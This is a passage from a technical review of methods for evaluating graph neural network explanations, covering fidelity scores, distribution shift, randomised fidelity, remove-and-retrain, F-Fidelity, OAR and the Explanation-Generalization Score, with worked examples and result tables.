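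Deletion can also break a graph into pieces. The grammatical parse of a sentence is normally a tree, so deleting any one of its edges splits it in two. If all the training graphs were connected, the classifier was not trained on any disconnected graphs.

Many graphs must also obey rules, such as valency, which limits how many bonds each atom in a molecule can form. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that removing atoms or bonds can produce invalid molecules that never appear in the training data. Even in graphs without such rules, removal changes the distribution of node degrees.

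### How unfamiliar graphs affect the scores

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on TR3, a synthetic dataset of 3,000 graphs. Each graph is a random tree with a house, cycle or crane motif attached, and the motif determines the label. The classifier gave whole graphs an average score of 0.958 for the target class, but only 0.438 when it received the motif alone. On images of handwritten digits converted into graphs, the average fell from 0.982 to 0.408 when only the digit remained. In one TR3 graph, the classifier gave the house motif alone a probability of 0.21 for "house", but gave 0.70 to a subgraph with less information about the class.

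This can distort comparisons of explainers. Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by the classifier's output on the subgraphs each explainer selected, and again by how much of each subgraph belonged to the motif or digit. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.011 on TR3 and −0.142 on the digits. On Graph-SST2, where human judgments served as the reference, it was 0.657, so the problem seems less severe there.

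The classifier also labelled many different TR3 fragments as cycles. A classifier without a "none of these" option has to assign every fragment a class, and the class it defaults to can determine Fid+. If removing a house leaves a graph that the classifier labels a cycle, Fid+ is high. If removing a cycle leaves a similar graph, the prediction is still "cycle" and Fid+ is low, even though both explanations are correct.

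A motif may score low because the classifier relies on something else, or on the motif together with its surroundings, rather than because of distribution shift. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues found that a GIN's internal representations of fragments from a toxic molecule lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. They also found that random edge scores had a better keep-only score than the true motif on BA-2motifs. They could not tell whether the fragments had misled the model or the model disagreed with the human annotations. Size may also have affected the keep-only scores, because they tested the random baseline on its full mask, which gives almost every edge some weight, while the true motif keeps only a few edges.

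*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* provides more direct evidence. It studies networks that select an explanation subgraph as part of making a prediction. One method in the paper uses the full graph for its final prediction, so its fidelity scores were sometimes worse when it was tested on the subgraph alone. Lightly adapting the classifier reduced the problem without changing the explanations, which fits distribution shift better than evidence missing from the subgraph.

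### A definition of a good explanation

To say when a fidelity score is wrong, Zheng and colleagues needed a separate definition of a good explanation. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a classifier with output $\hat Y$, a good explanation $S$ satisfies two conditions:

$$I\big(\hat Y;\,G\mid S\subseteq G\big)\le\zeta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|S|\le s.$$

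In this simplified notation, $\zeta$ is a small number, $|S|$ is the number of edges in $S$, and $s$ is the maximum average size. The first condition means that, once we know a graph contains $S$, the rest of the graph gives almost no further information about the classifier's output.

The definition applies to ordinary graphs that contain the explanation, while Fid− tests the classifier on the explanation alone. Suppose a classifier labels every molecule with an NO₂ group as mutagenic. The group is then a perfect explanation for these molecules under the definition, but its Fid− is poor if the classifier labels the isolated group as non-mutagenic.

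Even without any distribution shift, Fid+ can be low for an explanation that satisfies the definition. The definition requires an explanation to be small and sufficient, but not necessary. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either is enough for the prediction, one group satisfies the definition, but removing it doesn't change the prediction.

The definition of when a graph contains an explanation also matters. A house contains all the edges of a five-node cycle, so finding those edges in a BA-2motifs graph doesn't show which class the graph belongs to. Zheng and colleagues require the matched nodes to have exactly the same edges between them in the graph as in the explanation, which rules out the house because it has an extra edge.

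They also give a version of the definition that uses the true label instead of the classifier's output, and show that the two versions are closely linked when the classifier is accurate. If an explanation is sufficient for the output of a two-class classifier, it misses at most $\zeta+h(\varepsilon)$ bits of information about the true label, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $h$ is the binary entropy function. The result also requires that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation. The term $h(\varepsilon)$ is 0.08 bits at an error rate of 1% and 0.70 bits at 19%. The bound at 19% guarantees little because a two-class label holds at most 1 bit.

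The definition identifies features that predict the output, but the network may not use those features to compute it. If a network separated houses from cycles perfectly by total edge count, the motif would still predict every output, so it would count as a perfect explanation.

### When the ordinary scores agree with the definition

Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference Fid+ − Fid− ranks explainers correctly under the following assumptions:

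- A graph has label 1 exactly when it contains a fixed motif.
- Every graph with the given number of nodes can occur, and its edges are independent of each other.
- The classifier is always right.
- When the motif is present, the explainer returns all of it with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise.

On a graph with the motif, an explainer that returns the motif gets a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid− of 0, a difference of 1. An explainer that returns nothing gets a difference of −1. If the explainer returns the motif on a fraction $p$ of these graphs and nothing on the rest, the average difference is $2p-1$, which rises as the explainer finds the motif more often.

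These assumptions rule out the problem by definition, because every fragment can occur and the classifier labels all of them correctly. Real molecules don't meet these conditions, and neither does BA-2motifs, where every graph has a motif. The result also doesn't cover explainers that return part of a motif or add irrelevant edges.

Zheng and colleagues describe a case where the scores fail. A classifier outputs 1 if a graph contains a particular cycle through all its nodes and also has a typical number of edges. The cycle is the correct explanation. Removing it changes the output to 0, so Fid+ is 1. The cycle alone has too few edges, so the output is again 0, Fid− is also 1, and the difference between the two scores is 0.

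Suppose an explainer returns a random half of the edges. In a large graph, this almost certainly splits the cycle between the two halves, so the classifier outputs 1 for neither half. Fid+ and Fid− are both 1, and the difference is again 0. Zheng and colleagues calculate that the random explanation can score higher than the correct one, but their definitions appear to give a tie. Even with a tie, the score cannot distinguish the correct explanation from a random one.

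### Randomised fidelity

Zheng and colleagues' repair is to change fewer edges at a time, so that the classifier receives graphs closer to its training data. For the removal score, an experimenter

1. starts with the full graph and selects each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$,
2. deletes the selected edges and records the change in the output,
3. repeats this with new random selections and averages the changes.

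For the keep-only score, the experimenter starts with the explanation and adds back each edge from the rest of the graph with probability $\alpha_2$, then averages in the same way. If $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ denotes a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, the two scores for one graph are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=f(G)-\mathbb{E}\,f\big(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big),$$

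$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=f(G)-\mathbb{E}\,f\big(S\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S)\big).$$

The original scores are a special case, and the opposite extreme is useless:

| Setting | Graph in the removal test | Graph in the keep-only test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 | All explanation edges gone | Explanation alone | Ordinary Fid+ and Fid− |
| α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.9 | About a tenth of the explanation gone | Explanation and about nine tenths of the rest | Randomised scores |
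| α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1 | Full graph | Full graph | Both scores are 0 for every explanation |

The experimenter must therefore choose between a severe test on unfamiliar graphs and a mild one on familiar graphs. When $\alpha_1=0.1$, both bonds of an NO₂ group survive in 81% of selections, one survives in 18%, and neither survives in 1%. Only the 19% of selections that remove a bond can change the output, so the removal score cannot exceed 0.19 on the probability scale, even for a perfect explanation. A randomised score of 0.15 is therefore not directly comparable to an ordinary Fid+ of 0.15.

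The method doesn't require retraining or access to the classifier's internals, but it needs many more runs. With 50 selections per graph, scoring the correct explanations for a GCN took 49 seconds instead of 3 on BA-2motifs, and 302 seconds instead of 57 on a molecular dataset. The average scores were stable from 10 to 100 selections, so fewer runs may be enough.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the method. They assume that a classifier becomes less reliable with distance from the data, agreeing with the best possible classifier with probability $(d+1)^{-\delta}$ on a graph that differs by $d$ edges from the nearest typical graph. For $\delta=0.1$, this probability is 0.93 at one edge and 0.74 at twenty. They conclude that, for large graphs and few deletions, the difference between the two randomised scores ranks explainers correctly, again considering only explainers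 that return the whole motif or nothing. They prove that a lower bound on this difference rises as the explainer finds the motif more often. They give no matching upper bound, so the proof doesn't fully establish that the difference itself rises, and the case for the method depends mostly on experiments.

To check whether the graphs are more like those the classifier was trained on, Zheng and colleagues trained a small network to compress the adjacency matrices of BA-2motifs graphs into two numbers each. The motifs alone and the graphs without motifs were clearly separate from the original graphs, while graphs made with $\alpha_1=0.1$ or $\alpha_2=0.9$ overlapped with them. This measures similarity between adjacency matrices, which may differ from what the classifier responds to. BA-2motifs also has no chemical rules, whereas deleting even one bond in a molecule can break a valency rule.

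### The correlation test

The main experiment compares the fidelity scores of explanations with their known quality. Zheng and colleagues started with the true motif, removed a fraction $\beta_1$ of its edges at random, and added a fraction $\beta_2$ of the other edges in the graph. Both fractions took the values 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and they generated ten random versions for each combination. They measured quality by edit distance, the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the motif.

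For each value of $\beta_2$, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the average fidelity scores and edit distance, then averaged these correlations. Fid+ should fall as explanations get worse, so its ideal correlation is −1, while the ideal for Fid− is 1. The randomised scores used $\alpha_1=0.1$, $\alpha_2=0.9$ and 50 selections.

| Classifier and dataset | Fid+ | Randomised Fid+ | Fid− | Randomised Fid− |
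|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The dataset labelled MUTAG has 4,337 molecules, so it appears to be the larger Mutagenicity dataset rather than the 188-molecule MUTAG. Its motifs are NO₂ and NH₂ groups.

The randomised scores match the ideal in every row. The ordinary scores do reasonably well in three rows, and Fid+ is perfect for the GIN on MUTAG. They fail badly for the GCN on MUTAG, where Fid+ is barely related to quality and Fid− has the wrong sign. Both classifiers use the same molecules and motifs, so a score that works for one network can fail for another. An experimenter without a ground truth would have no direct way to tell whether the score works for their network.

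On BA-2motifs the improvement is smaller, and it nearly disappears when the ordinary scores are combined as Fid+ − Fid−, which has a correlation of −0.99 for the GCN and −1.00 for the GIN. The ordinary scores still give some odd rankings. For the GCN, among explanations without added edges, Fid+ was highest for those missing half of the motif.

When Zheng and colleagues varied $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the GCN, the correlations were strongest at 0.1 and 0.9 and weakened as the test removed more edges. They chose and tested these settings on the same datasets, which could make the method look better than it is. However, the trend is what we would expect from the distribution-shift argument.

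### What a perfect correlation means

Each correlation compares only six levels of damage, from an intact motif to one that has lost 90% of its edges, and the score at each level is an average over many explanations. A correlation of −1.00 therefore means that the average score fell at every step, not that the score can rank two individual explanations or two explainers of similar quality.

A simple approximation shows how little the test demands. Let $\delta_e=f(G)-f(G\setminus e)$ be the fall in the output after deleting only edge $e$. If each selection deletes few edges, or if the effects of deletions roughly add up, then with $\alpha_1=\alpha$ and $\alpha_2=1-\alpha$ we get

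$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}\approx\alpha\sum_{e\in S}\delta_e,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}\approx\alpha\sum_{e\notin S}\delta_e.$$

At a fixed $\beta_2$, the explanations differ mainly in how many motif edges they contain, so the randomised Fid+ falls with each step if deleting a motif edge lowers the output on average. The ordinary Fid+ fails this modest test for the GCN on MUTAG, which is good evidence against relying on it. Passing the test is weaker evidence for the randomised version, because other edges could matter much more to the classifier without affecting the correlation.

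The two sums together cover every edge of the graph, so their total does not depend on the explanation. An explanation that raises the randomised Fid+ must lower the randomised Fid− by about the same amount, so the two scores provide little independent information. This would also explain an exception in the experiment. For a GIN that classified nodes in a synthetic graph with grid motifs, both randomised scores had almost perfect correlations with the wrong sign (1.00 and −0.99), as we would expect if deleting a motif edge raised the output on average. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalised poorly on this dataset, although its test accuracy was 97%.

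Their case studies give a rough check of the approximation. For one graph from each dataset, they compared the true motif with a wrong explanation at an edit distance of 10.

| Graph and explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Randomised Fid+ | Randomised Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs, true motif | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2motifs, wrong | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, true motif | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
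| MUTAG, wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The randomised scores are better for the true motif than for the wrong explanation in both graphs. The ordinary scores are better for the wrong explanation in three of four comparisons and almost tied in the other. For the molecule, the two randomised scores add up to 0.395 for the true motif and 0.408 for the wrong explanation, close to the constant total that the approximation predicts. For the BA-2motifs graph, the totals are 0.171 and 0.112, so the approximation is much less accurate there.

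Gradual removal can also reveal effects that removing the whole motif misses. In the BA-2motifs graph, deleting the whole motif barely changed the output, but deleting about a tenth of its edges lowered the output by 0.169. The classifier may assign graphs without a motif to a default class, which may also be this graph's class.

Removing about a tenth of the molecule's bonds outside the true motif lowered the output by 0.303, far more than the 0.092 from removing about a tenth of the motif. Either the classifier relies heavily on the rest of the molecule, or losing even a few bonds makes the molecule too unfamiliar to the classifier. The scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

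Mild removal also makes redundant evidence hard to detect. If either of two edges is enough for a prediction, a test with $\alpha_1=0.1$ deletes both in only 1% of selections. Both edges then look almost irrelevant, as they do under Occlusion.

### Explanation size and the choice of yardstick

Randomisation doesn't solve the size problem. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, a selection damages a six-edge house with probability $1-0.9^6\approx0.47$, however many irrelevant edges the explanation also contains, and the whole graph still gets a perfect randomised Fid−. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fix this, so they compared explanations only at the same $\beta_2$. An experimenter with real explainers has no $\beta_2$ to hold fixed and would have to match explanation sizes instead.

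Edit distance is a good measure only if the classifier uses the whole motif. Zheng and colleagues consider this safe to assume because their classifiers are accurate. Test accuracy is at least 99% on BA-2motifs, but on MUTAG it is only 81% for the GCN and 82% for the GIN. Either the MUTAG classifiers don't use a perfect motif-based rule, or the motifs don't fully determine the labels.

Even an accurate classifier may need only part of a motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examines a GCN that identifies a node's position in a house motif. For some nodes, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction, as the whole house did. If a graph classifier likewise relied only on the triangle, the correct explanation would be at edit distance 3 from the six-edge house, the same as any other three edges of the house. The correlation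 test would then give a fidelity score no credit for correctly preferring the triangle over those other edges.

Some distribution shift also remains. In an extended abstract of the same work, Zheng and colleagues describe random sampling as only reducing the problem. A fixed fraction of a large explanation can still contain many edges, and some classifiers are unreliable after even slight changes. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) identify both weaknesses and, in response, also fine-tune the classifier on randomly masked inputs.

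## Scores that retrain the model or replace deletion

Randomised fidelity addresses distribution shift by making the removals milder, and leaves the classifier unchanged. Four other scores take different approaches. GInX-Eval trains the classifier further on graphs with missing edges, so that its training data includes such graphs. F-Fidelity does this training only once, with random removals, and limits how much the test removes. OAR keeps the explanation intact and perturbs the rest of the graph. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) measures whether an explanation helps a new classifier generalise to shifted data.

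### Remove and retrain

The idea of retraining comes from work on images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An experimenter

1. computes an attribution for every training and test image,
2. replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, most relevant first, with the average colour,
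3. trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images,
4. measures its accuracy on the modified test images.

A lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the removed pixels held information the new network could not find elsewhere.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

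They also built an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which put all the uninformative features first, looked good because removing features in that order made accuracy fall quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues adapt this procedure to graph classifiers. They remove the top 10% of an explainer's edges from every graph, then the top 20%, and so on. At each level $t$, they fine-tune the trained classifier on the reduced training graphs, instead of starting from scratch, and test it on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is the resulting error rate:

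$$\mathrm{GInX}(t)=1-\mathrm{Acc}(t).$$

A higher score is better. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards rankings that put the informative edges early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8}(1-t)\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big).$$

A 0.3 drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to EdgeRank if it occurs with the first tenth of the edges, but 0.06 if it occurs with the ninth tenth.

To check the procedure, Amara and colleagues created BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset whose graphs each contain two to five houses or grids. They compared three artificial rankings: motif edges first, motif edges last, and random. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after they removed 10% of the edges in the motif-first order, began to fall after 20% in the random order, and did not fall in the motif-last order. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three rankings, so an ordinary deletion test would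 have scored even the worst one favorably.

### Explainers against random edges

Amara and colleagues then applied the score to explainers on six graph-classification datasets. Removing random edges hurt accuracy more than removing the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer or PGExplainer. At a cut-off close to the size of the true motif, the gradient methods and Occlusion had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. GNNExplainer and three newer methods (PGMExplainer, GSAT and D4Explainer) did about as well as the random order and the true motif.

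These results conflict with those from ordinary fidelity scores. In the same paper, the gradient methods and Occlusion had better keep-only scores than GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. In the *GraphFramEx* benchmark for node classification, the plain gradient method Saliency performed best.

But "no better than random" is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the random order also did about as well as the true motif on every dataset except Benzene. This may be because random removal usually damages the motif by chance. On BA-2motifs, the comparison removes 30% of the edges, so a six-edge house stays intact with a probability of about $0.7^6\approx0.12$.

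Some explainers scored below the random order, possibly because of how their rankings spread over the graph. If a graph contains four houses and an explainer ranks the edges of one house first, removing those edges leaves the other three houses for the fine-tuned classifier to use. Random removal may damage all four. The explainer could then score worse than the random order even if it identified evidence that the classifier uses.

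Explainers are also hard to tell apart on the molecular datasets. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned classifier had an accuracy of about 91% on whole molecules and still about 85% after losing a random half of the edges. The score also depends on how edges are removed. When Amara and colleagues deleted edges, accuracy fell by on the order of 0.1, but when they set edge weights to zero, it fell by only about 0.01 because the network could still learn from the masked edges.

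### A retrained model is a different model

The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset has both an NO₂ group and a chlorine atom, and no other molecule has either. A classifier uses only the NO₂ group, and an explainer correctly marks it. After the experimenter removes the group from every molecule and retrains, the new classifier can use chlorine instead. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. An explainer that marked both features would score much better, although the original classifier ignores chlorine.

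Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is reasonable when retraining works well, because if the original predictions had depended only on the remaining inputs, the new network could have learned to make the same predictions with the same accuracy.

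If accuracy does not fall, the removed inputs may have been irrelevant or redundant. Testing several removal levels is meant to detect redundancy, since accuracy should fall suddenly when the last copy of the information disappears. In the NO₂ example, accuracy would fall once removal reached chlorine in the ranking. But the classifier ignores chlorine, so a faithful explainer could rank it anywhere among the ignored atoms, and the timing of the fall would be weak evidence about the explanation.

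Even a large fall in retrained accuracy doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with an example. Each input consists of two random bits, and the label equals the first bit. An attribution marks the first bit for half of the models and the second bit for the other half. Removing the marked bit and retraining gives an average accuracy of 75%, because the new model has to guess only when the first bit is missing. If the attribution instead always marks the first bit, retrained accuracy falls to 50%. The ROAR score therefore improves, even though the attribution now contains no information about the model.

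They found a similar effect in real image classifiers. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another, probably because larger solid regions are removed when the map is blurred. On photographs of birds, removing half of the image without using the classifier left a retrained accuracy of 28% when that half was one random block, compared with 71% when Song and colleagues removed pixels at random.

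An edge ranking can likewise be clustered or scattered, so a comparison on graphs should probably include random connected subgraphs as well as random edges.

The pattern of removals can also reveal the class. In experiments on images, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* found that the shape of the removed region alone contained almost as much class information as the modified image. Similarly, if an explainer removes NO₂ groups from mutagenic molecules and scattered carbon bonds from the others, a retrained classifier could recognise the mutagenic ones by their intact carbon skeletons. Accuracy would then stay high, and the explainer would score poorly even though it found the right group. The paper's own variant, ROAD, aims to prevent such leaks, but each of Song and colleagues' blurring filters still improved ROAD scores in at least 76 of 81 comparisons.

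Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating ground-truth explanations and other metrics, not for routine scoring. Retraining is well suited to testing whether a supposed motif contains information about the label, but much less suited to showing that a particular classifier uses the motif.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning once with random masks

F-Fidelity tests every explainer on the same fine-tuned copy of the classifier instead of training a separate model for each. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune this copy on training inputs after randomly removing up to a fraction $\beta$ of the elements (pixels, words or, for a graph, edges). Because these removals do not depend on any explanation, the copy cannot learn to infer the class from an explainer's removal pattern.

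The test itself resembles randomised fidelity, with a cap on the number of removals. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation of size $s$, the removal and keep-only scores randomly remove

$$k_+=\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad k_-=\min\big(\alpha(n-s),\ \beta n\big)$$

elements from the explanation and from the rest of the input, respectively. The experimenter averages the loss of accuracy over about 50 random selections. The defaults are $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, so a test never removes more than a tenth of the input, the same limit as in fine-tuning.

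The cap also helps with the size problem. By default, it takes effect once an explanation covers 20% of the input. Beyond that point, the test removes a fixed number of elements, so each irrelevant element added to the explanation makes the test less likely to remove a relevant one.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a simplified classifier and a correct ranking, the removal score rises until the explanation contains all the most influential elements. It falls once the explanation is larger than both that set and the size at which the cap takes effect. Tests on images of coloured digits showed roughly this pattern, with smoother transitions. Padding an explanation therefore eventually lowers its removal score, which does not happen with randomised fidelity.

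The experiments cover images, time series and text, but not graphs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so that the explanations had a known order of quality. They checked whether each score recovered this order. The table shows rank correlations for the removal scores of an image classifier, and the ideal value is −1.

| Images and explainer | Ordinary Fid+ | ROAR | Randomised Fid+ | F-Fidelity |
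|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row, although its correlation with LayerCAM was weak. ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order in two rows, so retraining did not reliably fix the score. All four methods had perfect correlations on the keep-only scores in these experiments, so those scores separated the methods less.

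On sentiment classification of sentences, ordinary fidelity recovered the correct order almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the text models' tolerance of missing words. When they masked 10% of the input, one sentence classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%, while an image classifier's fell from 73.2% to 41.8%. They recommend measuring this drop first and using the simpler score if the drop is small. The same check is easy to run on a graph classifier by deleting a few random edges.

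The default settings would be difficult to use on small graphs. In a BA-2motifs graph with 25 edges, the cap allows only two removals. An average Graph-SST2 sentence has about nine edges, and a tenth of that rounds down to zero, so the removal score would remove nothing and give every explanation a score of 0. An experimenter would have to raise $\beta$, which moves the fine-tuned copy further from the original.

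That distance matters because the copy is not the classifier under study either. Zheng and colleagues argue that light random masking preserves the model's main behaviour. On CIFAR-100, the copy of one network classified 73.1% of unmasked images correctly, compared with 73.2% for the original, and Grad-CAM highlighted similar regions in both networks on another dataset. Stronger masking made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. Accuracy changed more in other copies, falling from 50.3% to 46.9% for a transformer on CIFAR-100 and rising from 82.2% to 86.4% for a network that detects boiler faults.

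Even if the fine-tuned copy is as accurate as the original, it could rely on different features. In the NO₂ example, a classifier that ignores chlorine and one that uses it as a backup are equally accurate on whole molecules. Random masking during fine-tuning favours the one with the backup, because some training molecules lose part of their NO₂ group. The fine-tuned copy may therefore depend less on NO₂ than the original does.

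### OAR: keeping the explanation and perturbing the rest

OAR, short for "OOD-resistant adversarial robustness", leaves the classifier as it is. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".) Fang and colleagues reason that if an explanation contains what the classifier relies on, changes elsewhere should barely affect the output. They first define an explanation's quality as the smallest number of edge changes outside it that would flip the prediction. But finding this minimum is hard, and no set of changes may flip the prediction at all. OAR therefore uses the average effect of random changes:

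1. Train a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) on the dataset. This network compresses each node into a short vector and reconstructs the graph's edges from the vectors.
2. Keep all connections among the explanation's nodes fixed, and randomly add and delete edges elsewhere to produce graphs $G'_1, G'_2,\dots$
3. Run the classifier and the VGAE on each of these graphs.
4. Compare a weighted average of the classifier's outputs with its output for the original graph.

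If $L(G'_i)$ is the VGAE's reconstruction error, the score is

$$\delta(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f(G'_i)}{\sum_i w_i}-f(G),\qquad w_i=\frac1{L(G'_i)}.$$

A value closer to zero is better. The VGAE reconstructs familiar graphs more accurately, so those graphs get more weight. For example, if two perturbed graphs have reconstruction errors of 1 and 3 and outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, their normalised weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average is 0.75, compared with a plain average of 0.6.

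SimOAR is a version of OAR that needs less computation. It omits the VGAE, changes only a small share of the edges and takes the plain average. It is very similar to the randomised keep-only score.

Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers on four datasets with each score and compared these rankings with one based on recall, the share of ground-truth edges that an explanation contains. Their baselines were the ordinary keep-only score and Wu and colleagues' DSE, which uses a generative model to complete the explanation into a full graph before testing it.

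| Dataset | Keep-only score | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (synthetic) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Fang and colleagues call these values Kendall correlations, but the values match the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order, so a random ranking would average 0.5, not 0. Both baselines scored below 0.5 on the digits. The published recall ranking for the digits also puts two explainers, with recalls of 43.98% and 44.39%, in the wrong order. Correcting this gives SimOAR a score of 1.00 and OAR 0.87, so the VGAE did not help on the digits.

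One objection to OAR is that users must trust the VGAE, which is another opaque network. Fang and colleagues answer that SimOAR performs almost as well without it, and they recommend SimOAR for this reason. In a few examples, the VGAE gave low weights to molecules with broken carbon rings. But its reconstruction error measures how predictable a graph's edges are, which may differ from how familiar the graph is to the classifier.

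Fang and colleagues accept that the ground truth may not exactly match the model's decision process, but consider it informative enough to compare metrics.

OAR and SimOAR test only sufficiency and, like Fid− and recall, favour large explanations. Averaging over tests can also hide a small omission. If one decisive edge is among 50 outside the explanation and each test deletes five of them, only a tenth of the tests will remove it.

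### EGS: testing whether an explanation helps on shifted data

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues use distribution shift as the test itself. They assume that the substructures that cause a label predict it in every environment, while accidental patterns may not. An explanation that marks the causes should therefore help a new classifier generalise. The procedure is as follows:

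1. Divide the dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary classifier on one group.
2. Run the explainer on this classifier and keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph.
3. Find the connected subgraph that occurs most often among these nodes, and mark its occurrences as important.
4. Train a new classifier on the same group, with a penalty for relying on unmarked nodes.
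5. Test both classifiers on the other three groups.

The penalty pushes the gradients at unmarked nodes towards zero. The score is the relative gain in accuracy, averaged over the classes so that each counts equally:

$$\mathrm{EGS}=100\%\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{guided}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

If guidance raises accuracy on heavier molecules from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5%.

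Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using four architectures and eight explainers. They first guided the training with ground-truth explanations. All 32 main results for their main architecture, a graph attention network, were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%.

However, each result is the largest gain among the three test groups. If guidance had no effect and the three gains varied randomly and independently around zero, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight. Chance alone would rarely make all 32 results positive, but taking the largest gain each time exaggerates the benefit.

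The explainers did worse than the ground truth. On the mutagenicity data, most had positive scores when Zhang and colleagues grouped the molecules by weight, but input × gradient had negative scores for two of the four training groups. On synthetic graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most frequent subgraph was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important. The penalty then had nothing to act on, so guided training was the same as ordinary training. These zeros reflect the conversion into one common subgraph more than the original attributions.

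Even ground-truth annotations can score badly. On a dataset of molecules containing fluoride and carbonyl groups, the annotations received negative scores for two training groups when the model was a GIN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the annotations may be incomplete or that this architecture may not suit the penalty.

The main objection is that EGS can score a wrong explanation of the model above a faithful one. Suppose that NO₂ causes mutations, that chlorine accompanies it in light molecules but not in heavy ones, and that a classifier trained on light molecules uses chlorine. An explanation that marked chlorine would be faithful, but guiding a new classifier towards chlorine would make it worse on heavy molecules, so the explanation could get a negative score. An explanation that marked NO₂ would probably get a positive score, although the original classifier doesn't use NO₂.

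This is because EGS is meant to test the scientific usefulness of explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model. Zhang and colleagues want explanations that identify the real causes of a property, for uses such as drug discovery, and argue that fidelity to a model does not guarantee this.

### Cost, access and choice of score

The table compares what an experimenter needs for each score and what the score can answer.

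| Score | Main cost | Access needed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GInX-Eval | One fine-tuning per explainer and removal level | Labelled training graphs and a trainable model | Do the top edges hold label information that the rest lacks? |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuning per classifier, then repeated runs | Labelled training inputs and a trainable model | Does a more robust copy of the classifier rely on the explanation? |
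| OAR | One VGAE per dataset, then repeated runs | Graphs from the dataset and the classifier's outputs | Does the prediction survive plausible changes elsewhere? |
| SimOAR | Repeated runs | The classifier's outputs | Does the prediction survive small changes elsewhere? |
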